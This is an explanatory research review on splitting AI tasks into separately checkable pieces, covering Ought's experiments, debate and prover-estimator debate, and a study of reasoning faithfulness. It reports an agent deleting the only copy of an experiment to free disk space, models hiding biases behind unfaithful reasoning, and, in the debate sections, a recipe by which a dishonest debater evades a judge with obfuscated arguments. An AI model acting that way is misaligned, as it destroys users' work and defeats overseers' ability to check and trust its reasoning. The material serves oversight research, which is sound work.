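# The performance cost of splitting AI tasks into separately checkable pieces

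## Why tasks are split for checking, and how the cost is measured

Task decomposition means breaking a large piece of work into smaller pieces. In AI safety, it is used because a person, or an AI system weaker than the one doing the work, may be able to judge each small part of an answer even when they can't judge the whole. Researchers treat this as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too complex for people to check in full, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls decomposition a core strategy for it. But whoever does one piece no longer sees the rest, so the result can be less accurate, less coherent and more expensive than the same work done in one continuous effort.

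One reason to split a task is its length. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes rewriting Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programs, in a different programming language, with an AI model doing much of the work. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it by hand. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than a thousand hours just to read the original.

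Testing only the final result takes less work, but it can miss a great deal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. The researchers also asked six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell further as the runs got longer.

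### Factored cognition, and the supervision of steps or results

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by breaking it into small subtasks, each solvable without knowing the wider task. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning for deliberation, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, plus up to 100 assistants who are fast copies of that person. Each assistant also has only 15 minutes of subjective time, but to the person its answer seems immediate. Every assistant has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. The question is which problems the whole arrangement could solve and which it could not, however many copies joined in.

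The answer depends on whether the question breaks into self-contained subtasks, which someone can solve and check after seeing only the subtask's own statement. A language model works from its context, which is everything available to it when it produces an output, including instructions, documents and its own earlier work. Ought studied the idea in theory and also tested it with people, including in an experiment where programmers took short turns on a shared problem.

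Ought (2022) placed factored cognition within a broader contrast between process-based and outcome-based systems. In a process-based system, people understand what each step is for and supervise the steps. Training an outcome-based system adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result's score, and nobody supervises the parts. Ought used the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of process-based trust, since engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the modules, without having seen many similar telescopes deploy. Its outcome-based example was MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that resembles a model of the world. Training shaped that component only to help win games, so it may not represent the world in a way people can understand.

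Ought gave two reasons for supervising the steps of a task. First, in long-range forecasting, policy and similar work, the outcome is known too late to learn from, or is never known. Second, where the outcome can be scored, a capable enough system may raise the score in unintended ways, such as by tampering with whatever produces it.

Ought acknowledged that training the whole system end to end could almost always do better on any single measure, and that such training soon strips the parts of their separate meaning. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. A developer who splits work for checking should therefore expect some loss, and may accept it where one unnoticed error would do more harm than losing a few points of accuracy, or where no one can measure the outcome. A serious argument against splitting is that human supervision is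 scarce, and a developer might get more from it by specifying the desired result carefully than by designing and maintaining many small steps.

### Splitting the work and splitting only the check

People often confuse splitting the work with splitting only the check. A developer who splits the work has separate workers produce the pieces, each with limited context. If the developer splits only the check, one worker does the whole task with the full context, and reviewers then go through the record piece by piece. Ought split the work in its relay experiment and the check in its research on factored evaluation, where participants assessed structured arguments one step at a time.

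Splitting only the check takes nothing out of the worker's context, so it cannot make the work worse through lost context. It makes the reviewer's job harder instead, because the worker didn't write the pieces to stand alone. An error at step 140 may be visible only to a reviewer who has also seen step 12. The low scores of the six judges in Rahman and colleagues' test come from this arrangement.

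Training can improve on those scores. Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier, Scout, on runs with marked mistakes, and it located errors better than the much larger judges. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a benchmark of software repairs. The comparison was with a single attempt, so some of the gain came from the extra attempts. Even so, a developer considering splitting the work should first find out how much splitting only the check would help.

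### What a split can cost and what it can gain

A small invented example shows the main effects. A school canteen needs to plan lunches for 200 children over five days. The lunches must contain no nuts, never repeat a main dish during the week, and cost at most £2,000 in total. A single agent, meaning one model working in one continuous context, could plan the whole week. The canteen could instead use a multi-agent system, in which several model instances with separate contexts divide the task and exchange messages. In this system, a coordinator assigns each day to a different agent.

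Tuesday's agent is asked to plan a nut-free lunch for 200 people for at most £400, and to return the dishes, the ingredients with quantities, and the cost. This statement of what the subtask receives and must return is its interface, and it must be precise enough to check the result against. The coordinator passes the request on in a handoff, where the next worker sees the message but not the full earlier work. A kitchen assistant can check Tuesday's plan in a few minutes, but the plan for the week can still go wrong in several ways.

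- **Missing context.** The cook has written that the oven is out of use on Thursday, and the coordinator leaves this out. Thursday's agent plans a roast.
- **Conflicting choices.** Tuesday's and Wednesday's agents both choose pasta bake.
- **Errors passed on.** Monday's agent reports 30 kg of leftover rice when there will be 3 kg, and Tuesday's agent plans around it.
- **Failed recombination.** Recombination turns the results of the subtasks into one answer. Here one agent counts onions in kilograms and another counts them singly, and the coordinator adds the numbers together.
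- **Extra computation.** Five agents each read the rules, and the coordinator reads five replies.

The roast and the second pasta bake would both pass the kitchen assistant's check, because each plan meets its interface and the fault is in what the interface left out. Checks on single pieces therefore do little to catch missing context and conflicting choices, the faults that splitting introduces.

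In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) shows how large the loss from missing context can be. Five copies of a small language model had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. After discussion, the group chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence in a single context chose correctly in 92.5% of cases and used about a thirtieth as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Every copy mentioned both of its extra criteria in only 6% of cases, so the group had the facts it needed but rarely discussed them all. The task is artificial and the model weak, so the size of the gap is not a reliable estimate for better systems.

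Recombining the pieces is also a known source of failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that agents frequently fail a task as a whole even when they get most individual tool calls right or satisfy most of a plan's constraints.

Splitting the task also has benefits. Each canteen agent works from half a page instead of a week of correspondence, which helps because a model's accuracy can fall as its context grows. The agents can plan the five days at the same time. If someone checks Monday's plan before Tuesday's agent reads it, the rice error stops there. Zhu and Cai's (2026) review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, lists similar benefits, including less competition for context, parallel work and clearer responsibility. The drawbacks it lists are more computation, repeated evidence, and one model's error spreading through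 several roles. Copies of one model share blind spots even when they have different job titles, and Zhu and Cai think the case for several agents is strongest where the division follows a real difference, such as separate permissions or expertise that someone can verify independently.

### How errors compound

Catching errors early matters because the risk of failure compounds with each step. Suppose a task takes N steps, each step fails with probability e, and any failure ruins the result. The chance of success is then (1 − e)^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that at 99% reliability per step, this chance drops below one half at step 69. At 100 steps it is about 37%.

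If a checker catches a share c of the errors and someone repairs every error it catches, the chance of an uncaught error at each step falls to e(1 − c), and the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^N. If the checker catches 90% of errors, one step in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed, and about 90% of hundred-step tasks succeed. The success rate is 61% if the checker catches half the errors, and only 51% if it catches a third.

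These figures assume that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, that every uncaught failure makes the whole task fail, and that the checker never rejects correct work. They also assume that splitting the task into checkable steps adds no errors, so they leave out the handoff cost, the extra chance of failure caused by working from the message instead of the full earlier work.

Real runs depart from independence in both directions. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Part of this may be because harder tasks produce more errors throughout. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong outputs in its history, which is better evidence that errors cause later errors.

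By contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of requests to software services, found more success on long chains than independent failures would predict. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty subtasks, but it passed 72.7%. The sample of long chains is small (the 90% interval runs from 45.5% to 90.9%), and part of the gap may come from how the benchmark grades a chain. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not as a confirmed law, and reports that outcomes tend to be either fine or badly derailed.

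If errors persist and spread, recovery matters more than the simple formula implies. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of collapsing. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% if a run with an error has a 25% chance per step of returning to a clean state. These parameters are illustrative, but the researchers also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A scheduled check at each handoff would at least require someone to look for such evidence.

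### What a fair comparison requires

To measure how much splitting a task reduces performance, researchers run split and unsplit versions of the same task and compare the results. This comparison can easily mislead, most often because the split system has used more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the extra computation explains many of the gains reported for multi-agent systems. An equal-budget comparison gives both systems the same amount of computation.

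Comparing a single agent with a multi-agent system at "the same amount" of resources requires specifying which resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi distinguishes reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six at once, so the researcher should declare which ones the test will match before seeing results. To show that a multi-agent system gains something, the researcher must have given the single agent at least as much of the declared resource. A single agent that does as well with no more of that resource is enough to show that the multi-agent system gains nothing. Both sides should have any outside checking tool, since otherwise the tool's contribution looks like a benefit of splitting the task.

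The unsplit system used for comparison also has to be strong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model and the study also reported a baseline of several independent attempts. In 53 of the 123, the multi-agent system did not beat that baseline, and in most of those 53 its lead over the single pass had been within statistical noise. The nine studies are not a random sample, because six are sceptical audits. Many of the systems also have agents debate one shared question, so although the counts are good evidence about weak baselines, they are poor evidence about the effect of splitting a task into pieces.

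*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks. The team succeeded on 76.9% of tasks, 11.2 points more than a single agent with its original instructions. A single agent whose instructions had gone through the same automated tuning succeeded on 75.4%. The team's 1.5-point lead over that agent is well within chance, and the team made 1.8 times as many model calls per task. The model was small, and a stronger one might make better use of a planner. The same method applies to other models, with both sides tuned and model calls reported next to the score.

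Results should also be reported in percentage points, not only as relative changes. In the four-candidate experiment, five copies were right in 7.7% of cases when they voted without talking and in 18.2% after discussion. Discussion more than doubled accuracy, but accuracy was still below the 25% expected from guessing and 74 percentage points below that of one copy with all the evidence.

The benefit of splitting for checking should be measured separately. *WybeCoder* (2026), on AI systems that write programs together with proofs of their correctness, compared agents working in sequence with a system that divides the proof into subgoals. Dividing the proof performed clearly better with Gemini 3 and worse with GPT-5 and two Claude models. With every model, it made progress easier for a person to follow, a benefit that success rates don't measure. Researchers can measure the benefit by giving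 reviewers split and unsplit versions of the same work with known errors, then recording how many errors they find, how many correct pieces they reject, and how long they take.

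## People solving problems in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a second player, who had seen none of this work, took over the document and the editor for ten minutes. The relay continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

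The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems. Only 25 had chains of more than five people, and after 48 hours of work the players had solved four. That is 12 hours per solved problem, or between 8 and 36 times the estimate for a lone player. The ratio probably overstates how much time splitting adds, because it includes time spent on problems nobody finished. The average problem received 72 minutes, which might not have been enough for one person to solve the harder ones, even without interruption.

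The longest chain had 41 players, who were trying to count the numbers up to a given limit that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. They made substantial progress, but their code had a bug. The program used true-or-false marks to track which digits a number already contained, and one line wrongly set the mark for the first digit to false. The bug was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work, and it probably kept them from getting the answer. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand a long program and also find the one bad line in it.

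A problem about prime numbers went better. One player recalled that it had a clear intermediate step, which was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. This subtask was self-contained because someone could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other problems, the same player spent the whole turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but included no next step.

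Other relays fell in between. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure. Ought noticed three habits that seemed to help: using part of a turn to tidy the notes for the next player, writing tests for the subproblems, and keeping a task list that showed which tasks were ready to start. Each habit takes time away from the puzzle, so part of the time lost to handoffs goes to work that a lone player never has to do.

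The experiment can't show how much splitting hurts performance in general, because Ought ran no controlled comparison with people working alone. Some players could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions, so splitting the work may not have caused every failure. Most players were new to the format and usually needed several turns to learn that leaving the problem in good order for a stranger mattered more than pushing their own idea as far as possible. A few players did much of the work, and their effort was spread thinly over 40 problems. The relay was also only a loose test of factored cognition, since every player could read the original problem and all the earlier notes.

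### Trees of questions

Ought also built Mosaic, a web application that enforced a stricter split. A participant saw a single question in a workspace and could either answer it or pass parts of it on as subquestions. Other participants answered the subquestions without seeing the rest of the question tree.

Ought reported on seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. If that is elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total labour was even greater. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted, although Ought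 believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

The 90-second limit made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much text could enter and leave a workspace, such as 400 characters each way. Text limits test the idea better because they restrict context, which is what factored cognition is about, whereas time limits also restrict thinking. Ought also added "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. This shortened the sessions but left those parts of the tree untested.

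### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then divided the checking, but not the work, among several people. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence either way. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true given the evidence. At least four judges assessed each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

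The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Judges assessed each claim in three forms: with no argument, with quotations only, and with smaller claims that each had their own quotations.

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
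| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the full argument trees helped. But the results depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Ought chose after seeing the data. It aimed to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With two other choices of cut-offs, accuracy for the full trees was 59% and 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and the results don't establish that the full trees did better than quotations alone. No ordinary judge read a whole review, so the experiment didn't measure how much the split reduced accuracy.

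Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of the settings. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and no short quotation could contain them all. True claims ran into a similar problem, because a reviewer can convey over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

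Evans (2020) shared the findings with other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. One of them, Wei Dai, replied that the findings did not seem very conclusive, which is a fair assessment. The experiment shows that people working in isolated steps can catch some bad arguments, but also that a step small enough to fit on a screen can still be too hard to judge.

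### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that failures like the relay's were predictable, and that splitting problems is a dead end as a general strategy for AI safety. He described the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. His main target was what he called an infinite bureaucracy, an endless tree of assistants like the one in Ought's thought experiment. In practice, it would be built from AI systems trained to imitate people.

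He treats the workers in such a tree as imitations of people, so he thinks evidence about groups of people applies to them. He claims that groups of people are bad at dividing up thinking, even when everyone means well, because coordination and clear interfaces are scarce. For example, an assistant far down the tree might ignore its question and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each level may pass it on whether or not it is true, and a very large tree will produce many such messages.

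Wentworth also pointed to work in which one person has the expertise and another knows what is wanted. He expects a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than a business owner and a lawyer working together. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he thinks they haven't found a general solution.

He accepted that production lines and many competitive markets divide work well, but his last premise is that a safety strategy built on splitting requires nearly every problem to be divisible, and then every subproblem. A single piece that people can't divide may ruin the whole solution.

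Several researchers rejected the comparison with human organisations. In economic models, much of the waste in organisations comes from people having different interests, and copies of one worker would have the same interests. Wentworth answered that the start-ups he had worked at, with about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, still had plenty of coordination problems. Another researcher supported him with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk until they agreed that each person would pay the house a set price for the risk they took. The price helped because nobody could easily tell how much an activity was worth to somebody else, which is information that shared goals don't provide.

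Wentworth conceded more about preparation. Each new person has to be trained to follow an elaborate procedure, whereas a developer can work it out once for a single AI model and then run any number of copies. He agreed that this difference was real, but said that those who rely on it should make it central to their proposals and test it with people.

The reply about scale is harder to assess. In iterated amplification, a developer trains a model to imitate what a worker and its assistants produce together, then uses that model as the assistants for the next round. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds would approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers, or roughly 10^30. A tree that large might use methods that no human organisation could attempt, including something close to trying every possibility. On this view, a trial with a hundred volunteers can't test the proposal.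 Wentworth objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by suggesting that it starts to work at enormous scale.

Both points have some force, but if small trials can't be evidence against very large trees, they can't support them either. Adding workers also doesn't help when each turn is too short for reading the task. Before anyone played the relay, one of the researchers who defended splitting predicted that ten minutes would be nearly impossible for one of the harder puzzles, and later thought that 30 minutes each would have given much better odds. A small trial can test different turn lengths.

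Wentworth also relied on a participant's account that most notes were useless and that one strong player would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. That may be true of some relays, but in others, such as Prize Strings, players built on earlier work. The record supports the claim that inexperienced people divide unfamiliar problems badly when they have very little time, which is weaker than Wentworth's claim.

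### Evidence from crowd work

Crowdsourcing offers a longer record of people working on small pieces. On a typical platform, a designer divides the work in advance and makes each task simple enough for a stranger to learn quickly. This suits work such as labelling pictures better than it suits producing an article, because an article's scope, research, writing and illustrations all depend on each other, and someone has to stop contributors from repeating work and make the finished article coherent.

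Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, tried to extend the method to engineering and design. They replaced anonymous workers with paid experts and linked their tasks through handoffs that software could manage. Three members of that team (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) later argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. Their judgment carries some weight because they had helped build one of the more ambitious systems of this kind.

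It applies only partly to factored cognition. A Mosaic participant decides how to split a question after reading it, so no designer has to foresee every step. But a participant who sees only one subquestion can't tell when the plan above it has gone wrong, and can't change that plan. Fixed workflows and trees of subquestions share this weakness. The relay was cluttered, but it didn't have this weakness because any player could read the whole problem and start again.

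Research on crowdsourcing has also found ways to reduce the performance lost by splitting tasks. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers for methods that designers can apply to chains of language model calls. To get more varied responses, for instance, a designer can give several workers the same piece or let workers communicate. Both options use more labour, and communication also restores some of the context lost in the split.

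### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far, everyone involved has been trying to help, but a safety method also has to work when the system that splits the problem is trying to mislead its checker. Researchers have studied this through debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the judge can't read the whole argument, because one that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge. The debaters therefore break the argument into claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to settle.

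Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested this with people as the debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, nearly every step is sound, but a few flawed steps make the conclusion false, and neither debater knows where the flaws are.

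Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by running a reliable test, which doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on finding the factors. If the debate turns to one of these ranges, the dishonest debater divides it again. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat a real debate, because a judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, but they saw no similar clue in the physics debates.

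They also described a general recipe for defending a false answer. The dishonest debater looks for a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process many times. By the end, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

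Checking steps at random helps very little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 has a 10% chance of finding it. The honest debater may also need a long argument, and the opponent can claim that it contains a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments for comparison, and the largest disagreement over any of the final small claims was between near certainty and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide for the honest side, which is probably too much to expect of a person.

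Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a split argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. If the debaters had enough computation to check every step, they could write out the whole argument and skip the debate. Splitting therefore saves much less work than expected, since its purpose was to let the judge trust a large argument after looking at a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem probably also limits iterated amplification.

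### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a partial solution in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, divides the problem into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover scores points for getting the direction of the estimator's errors right, and more points for larger errors. In the last round, a human's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

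Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the error there is about 0.01. A prover who can't locate the flaw therefore gains almost nothing by hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can match any dishonest prover on average, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable means that, for every ε, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the errors change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however they are related.

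Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof that needs all q of its steps is much more fragile. In the worst case, the errors fall on a different step each time and the chance of failure is q × ε, so ρ equals q. With 100 necessary steps, a 1% chance of error in each could be enough to undermine the conclusion.

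Instability sharply lowers the score the honest prover is guaranteed. If the debate can go d levels deep, the guaranteed average is 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the last round is worth at most 1. For a proof of 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, that is halved at each level, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so the guarantee is 1/2,048. A reward that small is hard to train on, and it shrinks in proportion to the full length of the proof. Dividing the proof into more pieces at each level would make the tree shallower, but the bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

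The result is a theorem about an idealised game, not an experiment with trained models. Three of the authors found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected protocol rejects some true conclusions. If every efficient way to split a correct argument is unstable, the honest prover loses because the judge cannot tell that argument from an obfuscated one.

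## Questions answered through isolated subquestions

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a reviewer can then check the steps. This helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it actually determined the answer. Earlier studies found that models often gave the same answer after researchers cut or altered their written reasoning, and that they sometimes justified an answer without mentioning the bias that led them to it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether answering subquestions in isolation would make the reasoning more faithful. Almost all of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their model is now several generations old, so the figures are dated, but they measured both the cost and the gain of isolation on the same sets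 of questions.

### One question in three forms

One of the worked examples in their prompts is a question about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The choices are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

In chain of thought, the model reasons in one continuous context. It writes that the record holder is LeBron James, that his wife is Savannah Brinson, and that the answer is therefore Brinson.

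In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model still works in one context but writes its reasoning as questions and answers. Its questions are who holds the record (LeBron James), what his wife's first name is (Savannah), and what Savannah James's maiden name is (Brinson). The original question and the four answer choices stay in that context throughout.

In factored decomposition, the model first writes a list of subquestions, with gaps for answers it doesn't have yet: which player has the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. A fresh context receives only the first subquestion and returns "LeBron James". The model puts his name into the second subquestion, sends that to another fresh context, and so on. The context that answers "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" doesn't include the original question about basketball, which isn't needed to answer it. For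 the recombination, the model sees the original question, the choices, and all the subquestions with their answers, and it picks Brinson.

### What isolation cost

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one model of the Claude 1.3 generation for all three methods, with the same 14 example questions. They had repeatedly revised the examples to fix failures, including subquestions that made no sense on their own, so the results describe a fairly careful version of splitting. They tested each method on 300 random questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA questions need several facts, and the test used only those with a yes or no answer. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, StrategyQA has questions with implied reasoning steps, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

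| Question set | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, fresh contexts | Loss from chain of thought to fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% | 4.3 points |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 5.3 points |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 3.4 points |
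| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. Moving the subquestions into fresh contexts lowered them by another 3.8 points, about nine-tenths of the total loss. This second change also required the model to keep its list of subquestions up to date and recombine the answers under separate instructions, so the 3.8 points include any loss from faults in those steps as well as the effect of hiding the context.

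Answering subquestions in isolation lost about two-thirds of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Chain of thought was 6.3 points more accurate than showing the model the worked examples and having it answer directly, while the isolated method was only 2.1 points more accurate. On OpenBookQA, the isolated method was less accurate than answering without written reasoning.

Accuracy on StrategyQA fell four points with isolated subquestions, and was five points lower than with subquestions answered in one context. This set should have suited isolation well, since a reader can infer the steps from the way each question is built. There are too few questions to tell whether some sets lose more than others. With 300 questions, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 3 if the samples are independent.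 The uncertainty is probably smaller here because the methods answered the same questions, but losses of 3.4 points on one set and 5.3 on another could easily come from the same underlying loss. The average loss is more certain, since all four sets lost accuracy and the same calculation over all 1,200 questions puts it between roughly 1 and 7 points.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't equalize computation between the methods, a control Tran and Kiela later used for questions that need several facts. In the Radhakrishnan study, the isolated method made more separate model calls and still did worse, so a shortage of calls probably doesn't explain the result.

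Some of the failures came from the wording of the subquestions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that couldn't be answered without the wider question, got no useful answer, and asked it again without fixing it. The instructions allowed the answering model to reply "Unknown" when it lacked context, which at least made the fault visible. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) similarly reports that decomposed prompting helps models admit when they don't know something.

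Other failures were harder to notice. One TruthfulQA question is about when you should watch out for vampires, and the right answer is never, because they aren't real. In the isolated version, the model asked subquestions about folklore and got the answers that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that the moon affects them. A further subquestion combined these answers into "during a new moon", and the model's final choice was "in dark places". Isolation doesn't fully explain the error, because the version with one context also went wrong. There, the model established that vampires are fictional, but then asked about mythology and chose "at night".

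### What isolation gained

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested for signs of unfaithfulness in two ways. They changed the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed too, and they added a misleading influence to see whether the model followed it without saying so.

| Test | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, fresh contexts |
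|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to missing reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after a planted mistake (higher is better) | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when every example had the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

For the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for a final answer. The score is roughly the average percentage of answers that changed when some of the reasoning was missing. A model whose answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning would score close to zero.

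For the second test, the researchers put a mistake into one step, let the model redo the later steps, and asked for the answer again. The model changed its answer 33.6% of the time with isolated subquestions, 28.7% with subquestions answered in one context, and 9.6% with chain of thought. Part of the isolated method's advantage on both tests may come from its recombination prompt, which told the model that the subanswers were correct and that it should defer to them. This can't explain the gap between chain of thought and subquestions in one context, because the prompt for the latter had no such instruction. The researchers also judged that more than two-thirds of the altered samples contained mistakes that should almost certainly have changed the answer, so even with isolated subquestions the model often kept its answer when it should have changed it.

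For the third test, the researchers rearranged the worked examples so that the correct choice was always A. The methods' results differed little, and the researchers attributed the isolated method's apparent gain to noise.

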